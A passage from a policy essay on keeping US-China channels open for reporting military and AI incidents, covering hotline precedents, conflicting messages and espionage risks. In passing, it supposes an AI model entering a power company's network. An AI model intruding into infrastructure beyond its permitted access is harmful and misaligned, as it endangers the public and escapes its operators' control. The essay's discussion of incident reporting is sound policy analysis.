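Some channels have nonetheless survived periods of hostility. Washington and Moscow used their hotline over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, shortly before the US National Academy of Sciences suspended its seminars with Soviet scientists. When NASA suspended contact with Russia in 2014, it exempted the space station. In both cases, cutting contact would have endangered the side that did it, and this shared danger probably protected the channels more than any promise could have.

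A promise could still influence lower-level officials. Someone drafting a list of countermeasures in a hurry would have a reason to leave the AI channel off it, and a duty officer could cite the promise to justify answering. Giving the duty officer that justification may be more useful, since China has left the defence line unused without suspending it. Elmgren and Koh want both governments to formally recognise the channel and renew it periodically, but they would keep it voluntary and without enforceable commitments, which would make it easier both to sign and to abandon.

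After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that competition between the two countries would not affect their agreement on human involvement in military AI decisions, according to AsiaOne. When Trump and Xi meet in Miami in mid-December, they could say that it would not affect incident contact either. Such a statement would be easy to make, so Beijing and Washington should not rely on it too heavily.

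### Mixed messages and security risks

Critics can object that more channels produce more contradictory messages. If a Treasury official plays down an incident while a retired general calls it serious, Beijing has to guess which one speaks for the president. The Institute for Security and Technology itself warns against treating informal channels as equivalent to hotlines.

Governments should name one line for official warnings and have everyone else make clear whom they represent. Something like this happened in 2020, when participants in Track 2 meetings passed China's fears of an attack to the Pentagon and Milley then gave the official reassurance. The unofficial channels made the official message better informed. If governments keep a backup line for warnings, they can send the same numbered text on both lines so that the recipient can check that the versions match.

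The security objection is harder to answer. Every meeting gives intelligence services another chance to recruit a participant or learn something useful. But meetings also let Washington learn about Chinese AI, as the former officials quoted by Chow argued. One of them, Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, warned that cutting off contact would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This argument may persuade American sceptics, but it also gives Chinese security officials a reason to keep their experts at home.

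Limiting what each channel carries is a better safeguard. Elmgren and Koh would restrict the incident line to technical facts and exclude intelligence and arguments over blame. Even technical facts can be sensitive, since a warning that a model has entered a power company's network reveals that the network was open to attack. Bessent expects the two governments to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Test methods may reveal what a developer cannot yet detect, so experts should discuss them in a separate meeting. A spying scandal in that meeting would then give the governments less reason to close the incident line.

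Some added channels will not be worth the risk. A new dialogue with the same convener, funder and delegates as an old one adds almost no protection, and it creates another chance for the kind of scandal that Sagan's argument about redundancy implies.
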